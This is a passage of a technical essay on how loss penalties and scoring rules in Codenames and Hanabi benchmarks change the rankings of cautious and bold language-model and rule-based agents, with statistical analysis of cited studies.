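The study provides good evidence that the 25-turn rule ranks cautious agents higher, but none that the rule made any model cautious. The models could not respond to the 25-turn score because the prompts left it out. Players were told to find their words "in as few turns as possible" while avoiding wrong guesses, and after each correct guess the guesser was simply asked whether it wanted to continue.

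The loss rates also changed little between the two versions:

| Model | Assassin losses, single team | Assassin losses, two teams (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8% | 11.4% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 14% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 15.8% |
| Sonnet-3.5 | 22% | 19.5% |

These rates are not exactly comparable, because a two-team game may end before a team has taken all the risks it would have taken alone. But the order is the same in both columns, and Stephenson and colleagues also concluded that the models' overall willingness to take risks had hardly changed. Llama was cautious and Sonnet was bold under both rules. The change in ranking therefore came mostly from the rule and the presence of an opponent rather than from a change in how the models played.

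### From the 2019 competition to the two tracks of 2025

The 25-turn rule comes from a 2019 competition for Codenames programs, organised by Summerville, Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues describe the format as a solitaire version of the game. The score for a loss equals the number of words on the board. Entrants could submit a codemaster, a guesser or both. The organisers announced that they would rank each program by its average score over all its pairings, with the lowest average first.

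Playing with unfamiliar partners made losses common, which gave the 25-point score for a loss more weight. Kim and colleagues tested vector-based codemasters with guessers that used WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between words. Even the best of these teams won only 37 per cent of its games. Losses alone add almost 16 points to that team's average, so its speed in the games it wins has little effect on the average.

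In their own experiments, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the win rate and the number of turns in won games separately. They also gave each codemaster a boldness setting that limited how distant a clue could be from its target words. Bolder settings produced faster wins. Teams whose codemaster and guesser used the same vectors won every game, as expected from how they choose clues.

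In *Word Autobots*, Jaramillo, Charity and colleagues (2020) restated the 25-point rule but likewise averaged turns over won games only. That average leaves out losses, so it has to appear alongside the win rate, which they also reported. In one experiment, they made codemasters pay more attention to dangerous words by having them choose clues using weights of −1 for civilians, −2 for blue words and −3 for the assassin.

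The weights raised the win rate from 63 to 90 per cent over 30 games for a codemaster and guesser that both used vectors from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The team also won slightly faster, in 7.96 turns on average instead of 8.58. It seems to have become better at finding clues that were both safe and useful, since greater caution alone would probably have slowed it down, but 30 games is a small sample. Under the 25-turn rule, the team's mean score would have improved from about 14.6 to 9.7.

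The weights did not help every team. When the same GPT-2 codemaster played with a guesser that combined Word2Vec and GloVe, its win rate was 60 per cent without the weights and 57 per cent with them. The codemaster uses its own vectors to estimate which words are risky, and these may not predict which words a partner with different vectors will wrongly guess.

Stephenson and Sidji helped relaunch the competition in 2025 with an emphasis on language models. The new Codenames AI Competition has a single-team track, which keeps the score of 25 for a loss, and a two-team track, which ranks entries by win rate. Each entry goes into both tracks unless its creators ask otherwise, so the competition can rank the same agents under both rules, much as the study did.

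The organisers planned a round-robin stage to select four teams in each track, followed by best-of-three matches. Even in the single-team track, the final matches may reward caution less than the opening stage does. If the team with the lower score wins each round, a loss scored as 25 has the same effect as finishing one turn later than the opponent.

### Opponents of different speeds

In the study by Stephenson and colleagues, both the scoring rule and the presence of an opponent changed between versions. *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen, 2025) kept the measure fixed and varied the opponent. The language models played against a simple program that never made a mistake and revealed zero, one or two of its own words per turn. A team won if it found its words before the program did, and lost if it was too slow or hit the assassin.

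The models' team had nine words to find and the opponent had eight. Against an opponent that reveals one word per turn, the team has eight turns. Against one that reveals two, it has only four turns, so it must average more than two correct words per turn even if it never reveals an opposing word by mistake. A team that gives only safe clues for one word each is then certain to lose.

Hakimov and colleagues report detailed results for seven models. Against an opponent that revealed no words, the models won between 57 and 80 per cent of their games, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was second from last with 62.5 per cent. Against an opponent that revealed one word per turn, DeepSeek-R1 won 80 per cent and the next best model, o3-mini, won 50 per cent. Against an opponent that revealed two words per turn, DeepSeek-R1 won 22 per cent and the other six models lost every game.

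DeepSeek-R1 played more boldly than the other models. Across all the experiments, it revealed an average of 2.2 of its own team's words per turn, while the others averaged 1.5 to 1.9. Most models lost mainly because they were too slow, but Hakimov and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 lost more often by hitting the assassin.

DeepSeek-R1's bold play hurt its win rate on boards with more assassins. With no assassins, it had the highest win rate of the seven models, 87.5 per cent. With five, it won only 10 per cent of its games and tied for last, while GPT-4o did best with 37.5 per cent. The same model could therefore come first or last depending on how fast its opponent was and how many words could end the game.

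These percentages are rough because each condition had only ten boards, and the win rates leave out games that the software stopped when a model broke the required format. DeepSeek-R1's 62.5 per cent is five wins in eight games, and its 22 per cent is two in nine. The pattern fits what a race should reward, but the models' exact order could easily change with more games.

### When other mistakes also end the game

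A rule based on wins removes the extra penalty for the assassin, but its rankings can still depend heavily on how well agents avoid instant losses. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes an online arena where language-model agents play Codenames and three other games. In Codenames, the winning team receives +1 and the losing team −1, whether the losing team picked the assassin or finished more slowly. The arena rates the agents with TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's strength from its results and changes the estimate more after a surprising result.

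In this arena an illegal clue, such as one that contains a word on the board, also ends the game at once. Illegal clues ended 339 (38.6 per cent) of the 879 Codenames games in the final stage of the 2025 competition. Stephenson and colleagues instead asked the codemaster for another clue after an illegal one, allowing up to ten attempts.

The choice matters because agents differed widely in how often they broke the rule. The three leading entries built on small models each played 69 games, and their own illegal clues ended 4, 6 and 17 of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Codenames rankings reflect both strategic skill and the ability to follow the rules. An agent may give an illegal clue because it failed to check the clue, not because it accepted more risk for a possible gain. Its loss rate therefore shows little about its caution unless the evaluator counts assassin losses and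 illegal clues separately.

One team in the competition, Team GB, did report its assassin losses separately. It trained a small neural network to imitate moves recommended by a larger language model. This raised the network's Codenames win rate from 44.8 to 52.9 per cent and cut its assassin losses from 12.6 to 6.9 per cent. The team attributed the improvement mainly to fewer failures. Even if every avoided assassin loss had become a win, that would explain only 5.7 of the 8.1 percentage points gained, so the network must also have won more of its other games. Its play became safer without becoming too slow to win, but one cannot tell from these two percentages alone whether it took fewer risks or judged them better.

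## How an average score hides the trade-off

A team's mean score in single-team Codenames depends on its loss rate, p, the loss penalty, L, and the mean number of turns in its won games, m:

mean = (1 − p)m + pL

In the games that Stephenson and colleagues ran, Llama-3.1 paired with itself averages 0.92 × 8.89 + 0.08 × 25 = 10.18 turns, and Sonnet-3.5 averages 0.78 × 7.06 + 0.22 × 25 = 11.01.

Losses add 5.5 turns to Sonnet's mean and 2 to Llama's, which puts Sonnet 3.5 turns behind. Won games add 5.51 turns to Sonnet's mean and 8.18 to Llama's, which reduces Sonnet's deficit by 2.67 turns. These two differences mostly cancel out, leaving Sonnet 0.83 turns behind.

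Readers cannot recover either difference from the means alone. Llama's 10.18 could come from a team that never loses and always takes about 10 turns, or from one that loses 22 per cent of its games and wins the rest in 6 turns.

### The penalty decides the order

The two models tie at a penalty L of about 19.1 turns, where 8.18 + 0.08L = 5.51 + 0.22L. Sonnet ranks first below that penalty, and Llama ranks first above it. The table shows the same 200 games scored under four penalties. The last column is the standard error, which measures how much the difference typically varies by chance.

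| Loss penalty (L) | Llama's mean | Sonnet's mean | Sonnet minus Llama | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.14 | 8.15 | −0.99 | 0.30 |
| 19.1 | 9.71 | 9.71 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 10.18 | 11.01 | +0.83 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 12.18 | 16.51 | +4.33 | 2.11 |

With a penalty of 12 turns, Sonnet is clearly better, and with a penalty of 50, Llama is better by slightly more than two standard errors. Which model ranks first therefore depends on the penalty the organisers choose.

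An average can also give a catastrophe too little weight. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a mean success rate counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files equally. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that is safe 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 per cent.

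The separate safety score defined by Rabanser and colleagues still trades frequency against severity. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits a high-severity violation (1.0) in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation (0.25) in 4 per cent. These agents can be told apart only by the two factors, which Rabanser and colleagues also define as separate measures.

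### Most of the variance comes from losses

If s is the standard deviation of turns in won games, the variance of a team's scores is

(1 − p)s² + p(1 − p)(L − m)²

For Sonnet, the second term, the variance due to losses, is 0.22 × 0.78 × (25 − 7.06)² = 55.2. Sonnet's scores have a standard deviation of 7.55, so the total variance is 57.0, and losses account for about 97 per cent of it. For Llama, they account for 19.1 out of 21.7, or 88 per cent.

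The mean is therefore largely a noisy measure of how often an agent loses. One more loss in 100 games raises Sonnet's mean by about 0.18 turns, the same as taking one extra turn in 18 of its wins. If Sonnet had lost 17 games instead of 22 and won the other five at its usual speed, its mean would have been 10.11, ranking it ahead of Llama.

The same pattern appears across all 16 combinations of the four main models. The correlation between loss rate and mean score is 0.89. Teams that won in fewer turns tended to have higher (worse) mean scores, the opposite of what a turn-counting score might suggest. The correlation between turns in won games and mean score is −0.50.

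### Whether chance could explain the differences

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the standard way to test a difference between two models. Each model's mean score has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of its scores divided by the square root of the number of games. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Assuming all games are independent, 100 games per model give standard errors of 0.76 turns for Sonnet and 0.47 for Llama, and 0.89 for the difference between their means. That difference is 0.83 turns, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.9 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with either model being better under the 25-turn rule. A difference of this size would need about 440 games per model to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

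The differences are much clearer when loss rates and turns in won games are compared separately. The loss rates differ by 14 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so the interval runs from roughly 4 to 24 points. The mean turns in won games differ by 1.83 with a standard error of about 0.25. There is good evidence that Sonnet loses more often and wins faster, but combining the two at 25 turns per loss produces a difference that chance could easily explain.

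These calculations ignore that both models played the same 100 boards. If some boards are hard for both models, comparing them board by board removes part of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, comparing a typical pair of models question by question cuts the standard error of the difference from 6 to 4 percentage points. Also averaging several answers to each question cuts it to 1 or 2 points.

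Shared boards could also narrow the interval for the gap between Sonnet and Llama, but not enough to show which has the better mean. By Miller's formula for paired data, the gap of 0.83 would be significant at the 5 per cent level only if the two models' scores correlated at 0.86 or more across boards. Sonnet lost 14 more games than Llama, so on at least 14 boards Sonnet lost, scoring 25, while Llama won. Given the reported means and standard deviations, that keeps the correlation below about 0.8.

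The evidence for a difference in loss rates is stronger. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to compare AI agents that configure computer networks. The test considers only the cases where two agents had different outcomes. In one experiment, an agent that typed raw commands failed in all six scenarios, and an agent with a more structured interface succeeded in all six. If the two were equally good, a split this one-sided in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent.

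The published summary of the Codenames games does not show which boards each model lost. If the two models never lost on the same board, there were 30 boards on which only one of them lost. Sonnet lost 22 of these and the other model lost 8. If the models were equally likely to lose, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 1.6 per cent. If they both lost on some boards, the split would be more uneven and the probability smaller.

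This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Llama and Sonnet are the extremes of the four main models, and the most extreme pair in any group will differ partly by luck. However, Sonnet also hit the assassin more often in the two-team games, which supports the evidence.

### Medians, won games and win rates

Other summaries avoid the choice of L, but each has a drawback. The median, or middle score, stays the same whether a loss counts as 25 turns or 1,000, as long as a team loses fewer than half its games. A team that takes 7 turns in every game it wins has a median of 7 whether it loses none of its games or 49 per cent of them. If it loses 51 per cent, its median jumps to the loss penalty.

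An average score can be misleading, as it was when Sonnet gave clues to GPT-4o. That team lost 30 per cent of its games and had a mean score of 12.34, both the worst of any pairing of language models. Yet its median was 7 turns, the best of the 16 combinations of the four main models. Llama paired with itself lost only 8 per cent of its games but had a slower median of 9 turns.

*Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (Archibald and Brosnahan, 2024) found that almost every paper on Codenames programs reports the win rate and the average score in won games. On its own, the average score in won games favours an agent that wins only on easy boards.

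Suppose half the boards are easy and half are hard. Agent A wins every game, taking 6 turns on easy boards and 10 on hard ones, so it averages 8. Agent B also takes 6 turns on easy boards but hits the assassin and loses on every hard one. Agent B's average over won games is 6, so it looks two turns faster than Agent A, although it wasn't faster on any board. If a loss counts as 25 turns, Agent A averages 8 and Agent B averages 15.5.

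Selection of this kind can happen even when all boards are equally hard. If every turn carries some risk of hitting the assassin, a long game is more likely to end in a loss than a short one, so reckless play removes more slow games than fast ones from the average. A team that would need 6 turns in half its games and 10 in the other half averages 8 turns when there is no risk. With a 20 per cent risk on every turn, it averages 7.2 turns over the games it survives, although its pace has not changed.

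Jaramillo and colleagues tested teams of early Codenames programs. One team won 57 per cent of its games, averaging 7.6 turns per win, while another won every game, averaging 7.93 turns. The first was slightly faster when it won, but counting each loss as 25 turns raises its average to 15.1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

Kim and colleagues likewise wrote that a bold codemaster "performed decently" with guessers based on WordNet, where its best average was about 7 turns per won game. But every team with those guessers lost most of its games, and the worst won only one of 30, so its average comes from a single game.

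Selection may also make Sonnet look faster than it is, but it cannot explain Sonnet's whole lead. Even if Sonnet had lost on exactly the 22 boards where Llama's wins were slowest, Llama would still have averaged about 8 turns in its other wins, compared with Sonnet's 7.06.

The win rate has the opposite fault in single-team games, because it ignores speed. Two teams each won 81 per cent of their games, but OpenAI's o3-mini paired with itself took 6.11 turns per win, while Gemini-1.5 giving clues to Sonnet took 7.94. Ranking by win rate gives the same order as ranking by the mean with an extremely large L, since the penalty for losses then outweighs any difference in speed.

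Archibald and Brosnahan argue that win rate and speed cannot rank two teams when one wins more often and the other wins faster. They propose a single rating that gives a weight to each of the 36 possible outcomes of a turn, such as finding two words and then hitting a civilian. They fitted the weights so that the difference between two teams' ratings predicts how often one would beat the other in a race.

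The rating also implies how many turns a loss is worth. On average, a team that wins 94 per cent of single-team games in 11.75 turns has about the same rating as one that wins 80 per cent in 6.25 turns. Their mean scores would be equal only if a loss counted as about 43 turns. If a loss counted as 25, the faster team's mean score would be better by 2.5 turns.

The figure of 43 is no more authoritative than 25. Archibald and Brosnahan fitted their weights to simulated matches between randomly generated teams, and expect the weights to change with data from a different population.

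### When losses are rare

An agent that seldom loses may not lose at all during a test. If p is the probability of losing each game, the probability of no losses in n independent games is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a 1 per cent loss rate therefore has about a 37 per cent chance of playing 100 games without a loss. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 trials to bring this chance below 5 per cent.

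The ordinary formula for the standard error of a loss rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is no use for a clean record, because it gives zero when the observed rate is zero. A better approach is to find the highest loss rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no losses. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and apply it to samples of more than 30. Under the rule, 100 games without a loss are compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3 per cent. Other knowledge can justify more confidence that losses are rare, as with the GloVe team, whose way of choosing clues protects it from the assassin.

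Bracciale and colleagues set a far stricter target for network agents, a probability of about 1 in 100,000 of damaging an existing service. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300,000 runs without damage to show that an agent meets this target. No run in their pilot study caused damage, but with only six runs per agent in the experiment described above, the exact upper bound on the probability of damage is 39 per cent. The damage record also did not distinguish the agent that completed all six tasks from the one that completed none, since neither caused damage. Bracciale and colleagues attribute the lack of damage partly to agents abandoning tasks and partly to a network design that keeps customers' services separate.

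A record with no failures is still evidence, and Kaur measures its strength by how much it should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. It takes 138 trials without a failure to halve the odds that the true rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent, and 458 to reduce those odds to a tenth of their original value. Rates ten times lower require about ten times as many trials.

A very large penalty makes the mean especially unreliable when losses are rare. Suppose an agent wins in 8 turns but loses 1 per cent of its games, and each loss counts as 1,000 turns. Its expected score is 17.9. In a test of 100 games, it has a 37 per cent chance of no losses and a score of 8, a 37 per cent chance of one loss and a score of 17.9, and a 26 per cent chance of more losses and a score of about 28 or worse. If two identical agents are tested separately, there is about a 69 per cent chance that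 their scores will differ by roughly ten turns or more.

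## Hanabi: the same games scored with and without the penalty

Hanabi allows a cleaner comparison of scoring rules than Codenames, because researchers can score the same finished games under both rules, with no opponent to add or remove. A team that loses its last life gets zero under strict scoring and keeps its points under partial scoring. The rules agree on every other game, so the difference between a team's two averages depends only on the games it lost:

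partial mean − strict mean = p × q

Here p is the loss rate and q is the average number of points the team had when it lost. A loss in Codenames always scores 25 turns, but the Hanabi penalty grows as the team earns points. A team that runs out of lives forfeits all its points, whether it has 3 or 20.

Even under partial scoring, losing early is costly, since a team with no lives left cannot earn any more points.

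Rescoring shows only how a rule ranks agents, not whether training with the zero would make them play differently.

### Who uses which rule

Bard and colleagues score a lost game as zero, and Fukushima and colleagues report that this is standard in benchmarks for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Earlier Hanabi competitions let a losing team keep its points, as do many studies with human players. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues also do this when testing language models in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026).

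The scoring rule affects which advice is good for a player. Ramesh and colleagues tell their agents when the final round has begun, partly to encourage the last player to risk playing a card instead of discarding or giving a hint. That advice suits partial scoring, where a failed play on the last turn loses no points, but under strict scoring a team on its last life could lose all its points.

### Vision-language models

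*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten games, including Hanabi, to test models that take images as well as text. Its main results use strict scoring, but it also reports partial scores because so many models ran out of lives. Each model played ten two-player games with a copy of itself. All the models date from before September 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

These are the six models with the highest scores:

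| Model | Strict mean | Partial mean | Games lost out of 10 | Mean score in finished games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 13.6 | 14.1 | 1 | 15.1 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 1 | 14.9 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 13.3 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.9 | 11.6 | 5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 9.7 | 9 | 16.0 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations because every game's score is a whole number. For example, Sonnet's strict mean of 1.6 over ten games gives a total of 16 points. Its standard deviation of 5.1 is possible only if one game scored 16 and the other nine scored zero.

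The six models rank in the same order under both rules, but the gaps between their scores change greatly. Doubao, a ByteDance model, leads Sonnet by 12 points under strict scoring and by 4.4 under partial scoring. In the games they finished, all six averaged between 14.7 and 16.3 points, so their strict scores differ almost entirely because some lost more games than others.

Some of Sonnet's failed plays may have come from misreading the images, so losing more games does not show that it was bolder. When Xu and colleagues replaced the images with text descriptions, its strict average rose from 1.6 to about 8 points, though with only ten games in each condition, chance may account for part of the rise.

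The ranking itself changes among the other eleven models:

| Model | Strict mean | Partial mean |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| QVQ-Max | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 without thinking | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 without thinking | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2-vision | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 0.0 | 1.2 |
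| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two Qwen models from Alibaba rank seventh and eighth of the 17 under strict scoring, ahead of nine models that tie at zero. They come last under partial scoring, below a player that moves at random, which averages 1.2 points.

The Qwen models' scores are the same under both rules, so neither model ever ran out of lives after scoring points. Qwen-VL-Max averaged 0.3 because it scored one point in three of its ten games. The team finished those three games with a life left, so it made at most three plays in each, one successful and two failed. Two players start with ten of the 50 cards and draw one card after each play or discard, so the team must have discarded at least 37 cards to draw the other 40.

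That is close to pure passive play, and strict scoring ranked it above models that had put four or five cards on the stacks before failing. The advantage was only three points in ten games. But strict scoring also gives the nine models at zero the same score as a do-nothing baseline, although some of them played far more cards correctly than others.

Hanabi's scoring rule affects the benchmark's overall ranking. Xu and colleagues convert each game's score to a scale where random play gets 0 and a strong reference player gets 100, then average the ten games. With strict scoring in Hanabi, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro comes third overall with 20.3 and Sonnet fourth with 18.1. If Hanabi's partial scores were converted the same way, Doubao would stay at 20.3 and Sonnet would rise to about 21.2, so they would swap places.

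### A careful model and an aggressive one

Ramesh and colleagues ran a larger test of 17 language models that read the game as text. Each model played 40 games with copies of itself, ten for each team size from two to five. One prompt gave the basic state of the game, and a longer one added strategy advice, a list of what each card could still be, and an instruction to calculate probabilities.

Given the same information, the models played differently. Grok-3-mini, from xAI, consistently avoided losing lives, and its scores varied little. Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had lost two lives and then became conservative, but it sometimes still lost the third life before the deck ran out.

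Grok-3-mini did well even though lost games kept their points. With the longer prompt, it had the highest average score of any model in three-player games (18.0) and four-player games (17.4), and in five-player games it trailed o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.2 points. Careful play can therefore earn a high score even when lost games aren't scored as zero, probably in part because a team that keeps its lives can keep scoring until the end. Scoring lost games as zero would have widened Grok-3-mini's lead over Gemini wherever Gemini lost more games.

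Strict scoring removes fewer points when a loss happens early in the game. In one set of ten five-player games with the basic prompt, Grok-3-mini averaged 12.2 points, including one early loss with 3 points. Without that game, the average would have been 13.2. Changing the 3 to a zero would have lowered the average only to 11.9, because the game had ended before the team could score most of its points.

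### Human–AI teams and rule-based teams

Fukushima and colleagues scored three sets of two-player games under both rules. The human games come from hanab.live, a website whose community publishes its own conventions, so the players are probably more skilled than casual ones. The human–AI games come from a study by Eger and colleagues, in which 228 people played with one of three AI agents. For the third set, Fukushima and colleagues simulated 100 games for each of the 49 ordered pairings of seven rule-based agents.

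| Team | Games | Strict mean | Partial mean | Games lost | Mean score in finished games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 425 | 18.5 | 20.3 | 20.5% | 23.3 |
| A person and an AI agent | 2,040 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 57.4% | 16.9 |
| Two rule-based agents | 4,900 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 26.0% | 14.5 |

Under strict scoring, human–AI teams averaged 3.5 points less than rule-based teams (95 per cent confidence interval: 5.5 to 1.7 points less). Under partial scoring, which lets teams keep their points after an instant loss, they averaged 0.4 points more (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.0 less to 1.7 more).

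The formula p × q accounts for the change. Human–AI teams lost 57.4% of their games and had 8.4 points on average when they lost, so scoring those games as zero lowered their average score by 0.574 × 8.4, or about 4.8 points per game. Rule-based teams lost less often and had only 3.5 points on average when they did, so their average score fell by about 0.9.

However, the result depends heavily on one very weak agent, Flawed. The rule-based teams lost only games in which Flawed took part, and teams with Flawed lost 97.9 per cent of their games. Without Flawed, the rule-based teams would average about 14.5 points under either rule, and human–AI teams would trail them by about 7.3 points under strict scoring and 2.4 under partial scoring. Scoring losses as zero makes human–AI teams look worse with or without Flawed, but whether partial scoring removes their deficit depends on which agents they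 are compared with.

### Calculated risk and actual failures

Fukushima and colleagues also measured how risky each play looked. They considered every hand the player could hold, given the hints and visible cards, and calculated the probability that the chosen card would fail. For the red or blue card described earlier, this probability was 5/8.

A short count was enough in that example because the other cards in the hand had no hints. If hints also restrict the other cards, the calculation has to cover the whole hand, because only one card can be the last red 2.

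The average of these probabilities over all the cards that players chose to play is their accepted risk. Fukushima and colleagues compared it with the share of plays that failed:

| Players | Accepted risk | Plays that failed |
|---|---|---|
| People playing with people | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| People playing with AI agents | 39.1% | 22.7% |
| Rule-based agents playing with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% |

If hints conveyed nothing beyond their literal content, the two percentages would be about equal. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the percentages converge over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing extra about the hidden cards, and the player uses only information revealed in the game. In about two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the two differed by 0.01 percentage points.

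The difference for the human pairs is large, at 26 points. These pairs could play cards that looked dangerous, probably because they also relied on conventions, including the timing of hints. An observer who calculated the odds from the literal hints would call them reckless, but they lost few lives.

People would also have lost more lives if they had ignored the conventions and played the card with the lowest calculated risk, although they would have looked more cautious. On the same turns, that card would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, about three times as often as the cards they actually played.

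Accepted risk did not fall when the human pairs were down to their last life. It was 31.7 per cent with three lives, 29.8 per cent with two and 34.2 per cent with one. The share of plays that failed rose as lives were lost, from 4.0 to 6.5 to 15.0 per cent. Teams that reach their last life are likely to be weaker or in harder positions, so these figures do not show how the same players' behaviour changed under threat of an instant loss. Only 574 of the 9,017 human plays were made with one life left.

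### Cautious agents with different partners' results

The three AI agents in the human–AI games show that an agent's own caution does not determine how often its team loses. Outer gives hints that add to what its partner knows. Intentional chooses hints to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same, but also treats the hints it receives as signals to play or discard.

| AI partner | AI plays that failed | Person's accepted risk | Person's plays that failed | Games lost | Strict mean |
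|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0.04% | 40.6% | 34.4% | 82.0% | 2.9 |
| Intentional | 0.06% | 37.9% | 17.6% | 26.2% | 12.1 |
| Full | 15.4% | 38.5% | 14.4% | 61.3% | 7.2 |

Outer and Intentional were almost equally cautious. More than 99.9 per cent of the cards each played were certain to succeed, and four of their combined 7,600-plus plays failed. Yet Outer's teams lost more than three times as often as Intentional's, because people's plays failed far more often when Outer was their partner.

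The quality of the hints probably explains much of this difference. When a person played a card right after a hint, the play failed 30.8 per cent of the time if the hint came from Outer and 8.3 per cent if it came from Intentional. People took similar risks with both agents, but Intentional's hints led to more successful plays. Strict scoring therefore gave one highly cautious agent the best score of the three and another the worst.

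Full was the boldest of the three agents. Its teams lost more games than Intentional's but averaged 18.5 points in the games they finished, compared with 16.4 for Intentional's. Part of this difference may be a selection effect, since these averages leave out lost games. Under strict scoring, which counts a lost game as zero, Full's teams were 4.9 points behind. If both agents' lost games ended near the overall average of 8.4 points, partial scoring would reduce that gap to about 2 points, with Full's teams still behind.

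The software randomly assigned an AI partner for each game, which strengthens the comparison between partners. But two of the 228 participants made 53 per cent of the human plays. The advantage of Intentional and Full over Outer also appears when Fukushima and colleagues compare the same person's games with different partners, so these two people do not account for it.

### More accepted risk with fewer failures

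Off-Belief Learning gives a similar result without human players. It trains a series of agents that differ in how much they infer from a partner's moves. The first agent interprets past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it relies mostly on the literal content of hints. Each later agent interprets past moves as if the previous agent in the series had made them.

Fukushima and colleagues ran 1,000 games at each level, pairing each agent with a copy of itself:

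| Level | Accepted risk | Plays that failed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 21.1 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 23.5 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 24.0 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 24.1 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 24.2 |

The fifth-level agent took three times as much calculated risk as the first-level agent, yet it failed less than half as often and scored about 3 points more. It was better at recognizing which apparently risky cards were safe. Most of the drop in failures came between the first and second levels. Because the study trained only one agent per level, the small differences among the higher levels may not hold for other training runs.

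Fukushima and colleagues call the difference between accepted risk and the failure rate the convention gap, and they warn that a larger gap does not necessarily mean better play. Full's plays had a gap of 16.9 points, while Intentional's and Outer's had almost none. But Full failed on 15.4 per cent of its plays, while the other two almost never failed. An agent that plays only cards it is certain are playable has a gap of zero however informative its partner is, so the gap cannot be used to judge that agent's skill.

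### Fixed-rule agents playing with themselves

The seven rule-based agents make caution easier to separate from skill, because the exact amount of risk each one accepts is written in its code. Each agent goes through a fixed list of rules and follows the first one that applies. The agent called Outer in this group is a different program from the Outer that played with people, although both derive from the same earlier design.

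| Agent | Highest risk it accepts | Mean partial score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | None | 11.0 |
| Simple | None | 11.4 |
| Outer | None | 14.4 |
| IGGI | None | 17.0 |
| Van den Bergh | 40%, with more than one life left | 14.0 |
| Piers | 40%, with more than one life left | 17.6 |
| Flawed | 75% | 1.4 |

The first four agents are equally cautious, playing only cards that are certain to succeed, but their average scores range from 11.0 to 17.0. Their rules for hints and discards differ. When IGGI sees a playable card in its partner's hand, it tells the partner the card's rank or colour, choosing one the partner does not already know. Internal may repeat something the partner already knows, and it often discards at random.

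Van den Bergh and Piers also accept the same maximum risk, and both stop gambling when they have one life left, but Piers scores 3.6 points more. Across all pairings, the average risk of the cards they played was almost identical, at 8.2 per cent for Van den Bergh and 8.3 per cent for Piers.

Accepting some risk gives Piers at most a small advantage over IGGI. The difference was 0.6 points in the 100 games used for the table. In a further 1,000 games per agent, it fell to about 0.3 points, which chance could explain. The two agents also follow different rules for hints, so even a reliable difference would not show that taking risks was the cause.

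Flawed accepts a 75 per cent risk of a failed play even on its last life, and it gives hints at random, so its partner seldom knows which cards are safe. When it played with a copy of itself, its average accepted risk was 68.3 per cent and 68.5 per cent of its plays failed. It lost all 100 games, so its average score is 1.4 under partial scoring and zero under strict scoring. The other six agents never lost a game with a copy of themselves, so their scores are the same under both rules, and Flawed comes last under both.

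## Agents trained under larger penalties

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards and penalties for its actions and gradually learns to prefer those that have led to the most total reward. If the loss penalty is part of that reward, it can change how the agent plays as well as where it ranks. The agent may play more passively, or it may take a safer route instead.

### The cliff-walking puzzle

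Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that has to walk past a cliff on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. *QnRL* (2026) also uses this layout.

The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which sends it back to the start but does not end the game. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while the route along the top row takes 17.

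While learning, the agent makes the move it currently rates highest 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. Each step along the edge therefore carries a 2.5 per cent risk of a fall.

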